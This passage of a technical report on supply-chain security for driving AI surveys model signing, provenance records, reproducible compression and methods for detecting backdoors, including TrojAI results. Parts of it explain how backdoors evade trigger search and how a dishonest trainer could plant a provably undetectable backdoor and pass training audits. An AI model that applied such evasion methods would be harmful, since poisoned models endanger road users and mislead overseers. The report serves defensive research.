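The choice of test can change which model looks safer. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports tests of a planner called DiffusionDrive after extra training on difficult scenes. On recorded data, the version trained on one set of these scenes had the lowest collision rate of those compared. In the closed-loop test, however, it crashed 38.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original planner (37.5 percent).

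Closed-loop tests can also confirm part of a result. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines an attack on cars that share sensor data. The attacker sends false data during the drive, without poisoning anything beforehand. After testing the attack on recordings, the researchers repeated it in CARLA, where it caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. When the aim was to make a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it, the attack delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst of these, the car had only a tenth of a second left before a collision.

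| Most realistic test | Backdoor experiments | Did the test include an independent safety system? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data or photographs | BadDreamer, trajectory prediction, BadVLMDriver, graffiti | No, and no vehicle acted on the outputs |
| Closed-loop simulation | Movements of other vehicles | None described |
| Physical vehicles | BADControl, lane detection with traffic cones | None in BADControl; nothing prevented the crash in the lane test |

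In the lane experiment by Han and colleagues, a small vehicle hit roadside trees. That experiment and BADControl show that poisoned data can lead to a physical crash, but both crashes involved small vehicles without the safety systems of a production car.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated an emergency brake that used independent data, and Wang, Luo and colleagues included tracking, planning and control, but both groups studied attacks on untampered models. None of these experiments combined a backdoor with an independent emergency brake, so they cannot show how often a backdoored production car would crash.

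BadDreamer's 86 percent is therefore a rate of unsafe paths, not crashes. If every unsafe path would lead to a collision without intervention, and an independent brake prevented 80 percent of those collisions, the crash rate with the trigger present would be about 17 percent. The 80 percent is hypothetical, and the real figure would vary with speed, weather and the type of error. An emergency brake designed for obstacles ahead may do little about a sudden turn into the next lane, and it cannot prevent a rear-end crash caused by needless braking.

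A researcher could measure the crash rate by running the same triggered scenes in a closed-loop simulator with a clean model and a backdoored one, each with the emergency brake on and off. The runs with the clean model would show how many crashes the scenes cause without the backdoor, and the runs with the brake on would show how many crashes the brake fails to prevent.

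## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Hashes, signatures and attestations help developers keep altered files out of training. They can reveal that a file has changed and identify who published it, but they don't involve testing how a model behaves.

### What each record can show

Developers can compare hashes to check whether two files are the same. SHA-256, the most common method, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. Changing one character in a label file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. But a developer needs a trustworthy hash to compare with. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

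A publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and releases the matching public key so that anyone can check the signature. A valid signature means that somebody who had the private key approved exactly that hash.

An attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. A company might attest that its training cluster produced a certain checkpoint on 3 March from a certain dataset and backbone, each identified by its hash. The signature proves that the company made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

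*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also covers signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. In CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to trust, check the signatures, and can withdraw trust from anyone found to have made a false claim. This gives publishers a reason to be honest, but it relies on someone discovering the false claim, which is difficult if a backdoor activates only with a rare trigger.

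### One altered label file

Suppose a university publishes a small driving dataset of four files. Its signing program computes a hash of each file and writes the results into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest. With H as the hash function, M as the manifest and s as the signature:

hᵢ = H(fileᵢ)

M = [(name₁, h₁), (name₂, h₂), (name₃, h₃), (name₄, h₄)]

s = Sign(private key, M)

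A user downloads the files, the manifest and the signature. The user's program uses the university's public key to check that the signature is valid for the manifest. It then hashes each downloaded file and compares the result with the hash listed in the manifest.

Now suppose someone who runs a mirror of the dataset deletes one pedestrian from the second label file. The hashes below are invented and shortened to six characters.

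| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| images.zip | 7c1e90 | 7c1e90 |
| labels_1.txt | b24f6d | b24f6d |
| labels_2.txt | 09ad53 | e81c37 |
| calibration.txt | 5f3b08 | 5f3b08 |

The manifest's signature is still valid, but verification fails because one file's hash no longer matches the hash in the manifest. The program can identify the altered file, but the user would have to compare it with an original copy to find the missing pedestrian.

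The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but the university's signature would then no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would accept it. The user therefore needs to know in advance whose signature to expect, and to get the public key from somewhere the attacker does not control.

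Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a language model from IBM's Granite family. The user signs the model, verifies it successfully, then deletes its configuration file and runs the verification again. This second verification fails, although the weights have not changed.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned this procedure into a standard. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the OMS file format.

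OMS stores the signature in a separate file that accompanies the model. This file also contains the manifest and whatever a user needs to check them, such as a certificate, which ties a public key to a name. One signature covers the whole set of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration and every file would still pass verification.

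Hashing a large model takes time, so the software can hash several files in parallel. CoSAI notes that users can also check only the files they need. They must then check the ones their program will open, since it may load pickle weights even when the repository also contains safetensors. The developer should also reject any file missing from the manifest, because an added Python script could run even if every listed file were intact.

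Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate they issue themselves, a certificate from their company or an outside authority, or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With an ordinary key pair, the publisher has to protect the private key for as long as anyone trusts it. Sigstore avoids this by issuing a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job would use it:

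1. The job proves its identity to Sigstore, for example as a particular company's training workflow.
2. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
3. The job signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The publisher uploads the model together with the certificate and proof of the log entry.

Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. A company can also search the log for models signed in its name without permission. Sigstore presents this as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing such models, but the log only records signatures, so someone at the company has to watch it and act.

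To check a Sigstore signature, the user gives the program the model, the signature file, the identity they expect and the service that confirms that identity, such as GitHub. A developer who copies the expected identity from a fake model's page will be checking for the forger's identity, so the fake can pass. CoSAI recommends checking after download and again immediately before loading the model, since someone could change the files in between.

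### Adoption by NVIDIA, Kaggle and Hugging Face

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to check a signature, using DashCamNet, a detector for dashboard-camera video, as the example. The user installs the checking program, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the program to compare them.

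The model, signature and certificate all come from NGC, so an intruder with enough control of NGC could replace all three and the check would still succeed. A developer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the replacement. An attacker could also tamper with the checking program, which comes from PyPI. NVIDIA recommends verifying the program's hash during installation.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

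Users also have to choose to check a model's signature. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the checksums (a simple form of hash) of downloaded files. But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists six further steps for checking the signature, starting with a search for the right 64-character profile number, and many users will probably skip them. The steps also rely on NVIDIA's certificate and don't include checking Sigstore's public log, so a model signed with a stolen NVIDIA private key would still pass.

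OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype meant to spare uploaders the extra work of signing. The hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then displays the model as signed. This would help users tell a model uploaded from Meta's account from one uploaded from a look-alike account. However, someone who stole the password to Meta's account could still get a valid signature by uploading a model. OpenSSF calls the project an experiment, so it is not evidence that Kaggle signs all its models.

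Hugging Face also lets publishers sign changes to their models. It stores models in Git, which records each change as a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git does not check the author's name, so someone with access to a repository can submit a commit under another person's name. To prevent this, publishers can sign commits with their own key and add the public key to their account. Hugging Face then marks the commits "Verified". Signing is optional, and an intruder who could change the account's settings might be able to add their own key.

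The badge also appears on a 4.5-gigabyte weight file that the user jeffra uploaded with Hugging Face's Python library. Hugging Face probably signs such uploads itself, in which case the badge shows only that someone with access to the account made them. Signatures can also be difficult to check independently of the website. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user found that Git's verification command gave different results from the site because some authors' public keys were not available to download.

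The record of jeffra's upload includes the file's SHA-256 hash, which lets a developer check for a damaged download. But Hugging Face stores both the hash and the file, so the check does not protect against an intrusion there.

Since June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload models from an automated workflow without storing a long-lived password, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This feature works like trusted publishing on PyPI. It controls who can upload a model but does not add a signature for users to check. PyPI warns that trusted publishing does not show that code is safe or that its authors are trustworthy.

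### Alpamayo and the driving datasets

Alpamayo 1.5 is in the NGC catalogue, so under NVIDIA's policy it should have a signature. Users can check for a "Signed" badge on the model's page. But the latest version listed there is 9.94 gigabytes, and its name indicates 8-bit weights. If the weights on Hugging Face are at full precision, they are different files, and a signature for the 8-bit version would not match them.

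NVIDIA mentions neither a signature nor a list of hashes in its Hugging Face model card for Alpamayo 2 Super. An OMS signature would be a separate file, so developers should check the repository's files before concluding that the model is unsigned.

A signature from NVIDIA would be particularly useful for copies that other people host. z-lab's *Alpamayo-R1-10B* offers weights from an earlier Alpamayo model with z-lab's own software for running it faster, and Hugging Face counted 581 downloads in one month. With a signed manifest from NVIDIA, a user could check whether z-lab's weight files matched the originals. If z-lab had repackaged the files for its software, the check would fail even without any malicious change.

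NVIDIA likewise gives no hash list and mentions no signature in a 2025 version of the card for its Physical AI driving dataset. The card's "verified" badge applies to a commit that added a reference to the description, not to the dataset's 1,700 hours of recordings.

Developers can make their own manifest of file hashes when they first download a dataset such as KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo Open. They can then detect later changes to their copy, but not changes made before the download. KITTI is available both from its makers and from Amazon's cloud, so a developer could compare the hashes of the two copies. A difference would need explaining, but matching hashes would be less reassuring if one copy was made from the other.

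Making a manifest of hashes for the Physical AI dataset means reading all 133 terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, that takes about 37 hours, or less if several machines share the work. The manifest is small, and it is worth keeping because users must destroy their copies of the data when NVIDIA's one-year licence ends. A developer who kept the hashes could later establish which version they had used, provided NVIDIA still had the files.

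### Hashes that nobody checked

BadNets (2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained image models. The zoo was a wiki page that listed 39 models. Each entry typically linked to a short description with a download address and a hash made with SHA-1, an older method than SHA-256. The weights were usually on other servers.

The hash for one model, Network in Network, did not match the file that users downloaded. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, and none of the comments mentioned the problem. The researchers found from the page's history that someone had changed the hash once, but neither the old hash nor the new one matched the file. They suspected that the owner had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash.

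The study also found 22 linked descriptions with no hash at all. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly, but people who downloaded a model by hand could skip the check. An attacker could also have edited the wiki to add a backdoored model with a correct hash, and the script would have accepted it.

The audit shows that a mismatch can remain in public view without anyone reporting it, but it is too old and covers too small a collection to show how many people check models today. Similarly, the download scripts for some link-list datasets ignored the published hashes. Developers can avoid relying on people to notice mismatches by having their training software refuse any file that fails the check.

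CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature with the right public key.

### Records of how a model was trained

An OMS signature covers the finished files, so a developer needs further records to find out which data and software went into them. Many of these records use a format from in-toto, an open-source project, in which each signed statement identifies one or more files by hash and makes a claim about them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean describes three kinds of record that fit this format.

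| Record | What it contains | What a driving developer could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The model's files and their hashes | Checking that downloaded weights are the published ones |
| SLSA provenance | How a build or training job produced the model | Finding the machine and inputs behind a suspect model |
| AI bill of materials | The datasets, base models and software that went into the model | Finding every model that contains a component with a known problem |

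SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for securing software builds. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for bills of materials. SPDX began as a format for listing software, and version 3.0 added AI models and datasets. CycloneDX has a machine-learning version called ML-BOM. Cosign, a signing tool from Sigstore, works with both formats.

Suppose a car maker trains 40 models in a year and then learns that one version of a label file was missing labels for 45 pedestrians. If the bill of materials for each model includes the hashes of its training files, engineers might search them and find that seven of the 40 used the faulty version. If it includes only the dataset's name, they may have to investigate all 40.

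NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5 lists 17 public datasets that contributed to the training data, including DriveLM and LingoQA, but does not give their versions or hashes. If someone discovered an altered copy of DriveLM, a developer could not tell from the entry whether NVIDIA had trained on that copy. Such documents can also contain mistakes that no attacker introduced. In this entry, a note reminding staff to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model was left next to some of the benchmark results, so those results may belong to a different model. Signing the entry would make later changes detectable but would not correct existing mistakes.

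Most models on Hugging Face have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1,922,385 models and found that 7.1 percent listed a training dataset and 29.6 percent listed a base model. The missing base models are less worrying than the missing datasets, because a model trained from scratch has no base model. Uploaders can write whatever they like in these labels, and neither figure measures how many models are signed.

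Each change to a model also needs its own record. When a developer fine-tunes Alpamayo, the new weights have a different hash and NVIDIA's signature no longer applies. The developer can sign the new weights with a statement that identifies the original by its hash, then do the same for the smaller student model and the compiled version in the car. CoSAI calls this signature chaining. If the record for one step is missing, investigators cannot trace the model's history past that point.

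A complete chain can still be misleading if an attacker controls a training machine. If malicious code alters labels only in memory, as in the earlier example of cyclists in yellow jackets, a record made by hashing the files on disk will still list the correct dataset. The Ultralytics attestations had the same weakness, since they accurately recorded a tampered build.

### When the signed model is not the one that runs

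A valid signature on a compressed model does not show that the file was made faithfully from the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) studied this problem in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* for GGUF language models, whose publishers often compress weights that another company trained. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor during compression and sign the result.

To verify that a compressed model was made from the stated original weights, someone else has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found a suitable file in 198. The original weights and other necessary data were available for 148. Nineteen model cards gave the version of the compression software. None recorded all the details of the compiler, processor and arithmetic settings, so none met the study's standard for independent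 verification.

This result partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for those settings. Some files can still be reproduced with information that the cards leave out. In a trial with four repositories, the cards alone did not give enough information to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After Liu and Tsai supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each block of weights, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Five of the eight matched on ARM processors, the type found in most phones.

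The remedy is a particular compiler setting. With it, all the machines tested produced the same file, and perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, rose by only 0.06 percent.

If the outputs do not match exactly, a verifier has to decide which differences come from tampering. Liu and Tsai found that up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, or 20 million in a model with 10 billion, could be changed without the outputs differing more than they normally do between machines running the unaltered model. The share was larger if the verifier had to allow for a wider range of machines. Their statistical test missed one targeted change entirely, so they recommend requiring an exact match.

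A car maker that compresses its own models is in a better position than these users, because it has the original weights and can record every setting. It could repeat the compression on a separate machine and compare hashes. This would probably expose malicious code that had changed the weights on one of the machines. It would not expose the attack described earlier, in which someone chooses the original weights so that normal rounding activates a backdoor, because both machines would produce the same backdoored file.

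### Proving which data a model learned from

A training record lists the data that a developer claims to have used. An auditor could check that claim by repeating the training. The developer would save checkpoints during training, together with the order of the examples and the program's random choices. The auditor would load one checkpoint, train on the recorded examples and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint.

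Repeating the whole process would cost about as much as the original training, so the auditor might check only a sample. Suppose training has N segments, the developer secretly used other data in m of them, and the auditor repeats k segments chosen at random. The chance of missing all the altered segments is approximately

P = (1 − k/N)ᵐ

With 1,000 segments, 10 of them altered, and 100 checks, the auditor has a 35 percent chance of missing every altered segment. Reducing this to 5 percent would take about 260 checks, which means repeating more than a quarter of the original training. If only one segment were altered, the auditor would need 950 checks to reach the same 5 percent. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a small amount of poisoned data.

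Different processors can also produce slightly different weights from the same training data. The auditor would have to use the same hardware and settings or tolerate small differences, among which a careful attacker might hide changes. Liu and Tsai's figure of 0.2 percent concerns compression, so it does not measure how much an attacker could hide in a training run.

The auditor also needs the data, so Alpamayo cannot be checked independently. A developer who used the public Physical AI dataset may have had to delete their copy before the audit.

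Trusted hardware could let an auditor check a computation without repeating it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The auditor would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, such as NVIDIA, and check that the program did what the developer claimed. CoSAI lists combining model signing with such hardware as future research.

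Both methods could show that a model came from a particular dataset. Neither would show that the dataset was free of poisoned examples.

### Valid signatures on tampered artefacts

Google (2025), which helped develop OMS, says OMS is meant to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. If those developers unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, its signature will still verify correctly, because the backdoored model is the one they created.

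Signing helps prevent model and dataset poisoning, as Red Hat says, but only when someone makes the changes after the publisher has signed. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* promises claims that users can check without having to trust whoever trained the model. Users can check a file's hash this way, but unless they can repeat the training, they have to trust the trainer's account of it.

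| What happens | Does the publisher's signature verify? | What else might reveal the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror deletes labels from a signed dataset | No | Comparison with another copy |
| A thief with the publisher's hub password replaces the weights but does not have the signing key | No | The hub's history of changes |
| A thief signs altered weights with the publisher's key | Yes | Hashes that users saved earlier |
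| A contractor deletes labels before the publisher signs the dataset | Yes | Comparison of the labels with the recordings |
| Malicious code alters the weights before the publisher signs them | Yes | Repeating the training on a clean machine |
| The publisher plants a backdoor deliberately | Yes | Tests of the model |

A valid signature on a bad file can still narrow an investigation. If a developer downloads a dataset from a mirror and finds that 45 pedestrian labels are missing, but the publisher's signature verifies, the labels were already missing when the publisher signed the dataset, unless someone stole the signing key. Investigators can then rule out the mirror and concentrate on the publisher and its labelling contractors.

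## Testing datasets and models for hidden tampering

A valid signature does not rule out poisoned labels or a backdoor, so a developer also has to examine the data or test the trained model. Existing detection methods work best on small image classifiers with simple triggers. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical test can find every backdoor.

### Checking a sample by hand

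The simplest test is to look at some of the records. If an attacker has poisoned a share p of a large dataset and an auditor checks n records chosen at random, the chance of missing every poisoned record is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker poisoned 5 percent of a dataset, an auditor who checks 100 random records has a 0.6 percent chance of finding no poisoned ones. If the attacker poisoned only 0.1 percent, that chance is 90 percent, and the auditor would have to check about 3,000 records to reduce it to 5 percent. In the lane-detection experiment described earlier, 20 altered images out of 3,626 were enough to plant a backdoor. An auditor would have to check about 500 images, a seventh of the dataset, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one altered image.

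Auditors are more likely to find poisoned records if they sample the groups an attacker is most likely to target. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 records are poisoned, all of them among the 5,000 that show pedestrians. A random sample of 100 from the whole dataset will miss all the poisoned records 90 percent of the time, but a random sample of 100 from the pedestrian records will miss them all only 13 percent of the time.

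The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned record they check. If they recognise only a share r, the chance of missing the attack becomes (1 − rp)ⁿ. In the lidar experiment with disguised points, online participants spotted 13.5 percent of the fake vehicles. At that rate, an auditor checking 100 records from a dataset that is 5 percent poisoned would miss the attack about half the time instead of 0.6 percent of the time.

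### Looking for outliers in a model's features

A model trained on poisoned data has to recognise the trigger, so it often gives poisoned examples different internal features from clean ones with the same label. A method called spectral signatures looks for this difference. The developer first trains a model on the suspect dataset, then takes one class at a time:

1. Run every training example with that label through the model and record its features rᵢ from a late layer.
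2. Calculate the average features r̄ and subtract them from each example's features.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose 100 images are labeled "speed limit", but five of them show stop signs with a sticker. Along v, the 95 genuine images have the value 0 and the five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each genuine image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25.

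Real features also vary for reasons unrelated to tampering. If the genuine images include both day and night scenes, v may point along that difference, and the method will then discard harmless night scenes. The developer also has to decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many the attacker added.

Activation clustering uses the same features but sorts each class into two groups. After reducing the features to a few dimensions, it chooses two centres, c₁ and c₂, that make this sum as small as possible:

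Σ min(‖rᵢ − c₁‖², ‖rᵢ − c₂‖²)

The procedure assigns each example to the group with the nearer centre. A small, clearly separate group may contain the poisoned examples, so the developer looks at some of its images. The procedure produces two groups even in a clean dataset, and a small group could be signs photographed in snow.

### Searching for the trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search. Neural Cleanse works backwards from the model instead. For each possible answer t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for almost any image. It describes the patch with a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the patch covers the image, and a pattern Δ, which sets its colours:

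x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program starts with a random patch and adjusts it in small steps to minimise

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is low when the model f outputs t, the second is low when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between them. Making a clean model classify every sign as a speed limit should take a large patch, but a patch the size of the attacker's sticker may be enough for a backdoored model.

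Neural Cleanse then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for seven classes of sign cover 50, 55, 60, 62, 65, 70 and 12 pixels. The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 5. The program divides each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.4. The 12-pixel patch scores 48 / 7.4 = 6.5, well above the usual threshold of 2, so the program flags that class.

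### Comparing a suspect model with others

A developer can also run a suspect model f and an independently trained model g on the same n inputs and count how often they disagree:

d = (1/n) × (number of inputs on which f and g give different answers)

For models that output a path, the developer would instead measure the distance between the two models' paths. The second model should be trained on different data and come from a different publisher, because two models trained on the same poisoned dataset may share a backdoor.

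Comparing two models' outputs on ordinary inputs reveals very little about tampering. Two untampered models might disagree on 4 percent of scenes. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one scene in 10,000, the backdoor adds at most 0.01 percentage points to that rate. The comparison is much more useful on scenes that contain a suspected trigger.

Other methods compare model weights. A developer who receives a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model can subtract the original's weights and look for odd changes. This would suit someone checking another party's version of Alpamayo against NVIDIA's, but it would not find a backdoor already in the original. When there is no original to compare against, researchers train many clean and backdoored models of the same design, then train a classifier to distinguish them by their weights.

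| Method | Access needed | Data or models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The training data and a model trained on it | No clean data, but trusted examples help in judging the results |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights | A small set of clean images |
| Comparing outputs | The model's answers only | An independent model and suitable test scenes |
| Comparing weights | The model's weights | The original model, or many clean and backdoored examples |

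*ServeGuard* (2026) points out that such detectors all rely on a reference, whether data, known behaviour or a population of other models. The test is weaker if a developer gets both the model and the reference from the same source.

### Why driving models are harder to test

Neural Cleanse searches for one patch per class, which is manageable for a classifier with 20 kinds of sign. An object detector proposes many boxes in every image, each with its own class and position, so the search has to cover which kind of object the attacker targets, what the detector should mistake it for, and which boxes should change. The attacker might also want a box to disappear, move or appear on an empty road.

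The trigger may be a physical object rather than a patch. Zhou and colleagues used cups, bottles and boxes as triggers for a real robot arm. A search for one fixed pixel pattern may miss an object such as a cargo bag or a traffic cone, because it looks different from every side. The two-cone backdoor also depends on how the cones stand relative to each other.

A lane detector outputs a set of points instead of a class, so a tester can't search for hidden triggers one class at a time. The tester has to decide which shifts in those points count as suspicious, since they could move by any amount in any direction. A patch of colour means little in a lidar scan, so the search there has to add points in a shape that a solid object could produce. Otherwise it may find a pattern that fools the model but could never occur on a road.

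Outlier methods compare examples with the same label, but one street scene can contain 30 objects with different labels, so the developer has to extract features for each object separately. If the attacker has deleted a pedestrian's bounding box, there is no labelled object to examine.

ODSCAN, a method from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, adapts trigger search to object detectors. It first uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes an attacker is most likely to have linked, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". It then places a trial patch on or near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch for a few steps to make the detector label the surrounding boxes as the second class. After that, it continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. It restricts the patch to an adjustable polygon to avoid impossible triggers.

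ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds to check an object detector for backdoors, while Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took 50 hours on average. The contest for which researchers developed ODSCAN allowed ten minutes per model. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, it reached an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classifiers.

In its last step, ODSCAN decides whether the patch it found is a planted trigger. Some patches fool ordinary detectors more than half the time, while the search's reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50 to 70 percent of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the detector is about the changed boxes. It searches only for polygonal triggers, which makes sense for stickers but is less suited to backdoors triggered by three-dimensional objects.

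### The TrojAI programme

The contest was part of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

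In some of the early tests, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, for example from the Cityscapes driving dataset, and used coloured polygons as triggers. Later rounds covered object detectors, language models, malware filters and game-playing agents, but not lane detectors, segmentation models or lidar.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best results from trigger search in the vision rounds:

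| Round | Type of model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Image classifier | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Image classifier | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detector | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifier | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 0.93 |

The August 2022 score is higher than the February 2023 score partly because the earlier round was easier, with only two detector designs and one dataset. On the February 2023 models, a method that examined only the weights scored 0.75, but the same approach reached 0.99 on some malware filters.

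The false-alarm rate depends on where the user sets the threshold, so it cannot be determined from these scores alone. If the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two equally wide bell curves, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 finds about 67 percent of the backdoored models at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and about 40 percent at a 1 percent rate.

False alarms matter more outside the contest, where backdoors are presumably much rarer. If a company screened 10,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, the detector with the 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about seven of the ten along with about 500 clean models, so only about one in 75 flagged models would have a backdoor.

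Many of TrojAI's false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may partly rely on the grass, so a patch of grass can change its answer even though nobody planted a trigger. Ex-Ray compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner improved the scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent. A car maker would still want to fix a natural trojan, because someone could exploit it on the road.

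The detectors were also tuned to the contest. Early rounds provided about 1,000 labelled models to learn from, but later rounds sometimes provided only one clean model and one with a backdoor. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. A developer testing one downloaded driving model may have no labelled examples. One of the more successful methods for this situation trains several student models to imitate the suspect model, then tests whether they differ from it in ways that suggest a backdoor.

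Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, because a backdoor can spread across many small changes. TrojAI's models had up to 9 billion parameters, while Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion.

An attacker may also accept a less reliable backdoor. Researchers tried the programme's detectors on language models whose triggers worked less often than the contest required. For models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In a later round with larger models, which used only 12 backdoored models for this test, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the original models, but one did about as well as guessing on the less reliable backdoors. The result still matters for cars because an attacker who can show a trigger to thousands of vehicles does not need it to work every time.

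### What recent attack papers report

Researchers who design new backdoors usually test them against existing defences. Zhang and colleagues, whose triggers made segmentation models label cars as road, tried six well-known defences and found that none reliably stopped the attacks. Zhou and colleagues report that their robot backdoor also withstood standard defences.

Other researchers have designed attacks to defeat trigger search. TrojAI's team at Indiana University noticed that the search succeeds partly because a backdoored model keeps giving the attacker's answer when the trigger changes slightly, so the search can approach the trigger in small steps. The team's GRASP method makes the backdoor respond to a narrower range of patterns, which leaves fewer near matches to guide the search.

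These papers show that passing a standard test does not rule out a backdoor. They are weaker evidence of how often the tests fail in general, because researchers have little reason to publish an attack that every defence catches. A narrow trigger may also be harder to use on a road, where distance and light change how it looks.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Researchers kept improving attacks and defences in turn until Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether defenders could ever win. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they proved two main results about a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer.

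The first method works on any classifier when the customer can only submit inputs and see answers. It uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign models. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's normal answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the customer could test the model for years without finding an input that activates the backdoor.

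This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A customer who can read the weights may still notice the checker, because the proof does not guarantee that it is hidden from them.

The second result also applies to a customer who has all the weights and training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One type is called random Fourier features:

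h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input. The training program picks gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks the gᵢ so that, for a secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

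To find the backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish these gᵢ from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can do this unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers consider these problems so hard that they base new encryption methods on them. Under a different assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron.

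The second result also shows how a dishonest trainer could pass the training audits described earlier. The trainer can run the correct program on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeated the training with the recorded random numbers would get the same model and approve it. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer.

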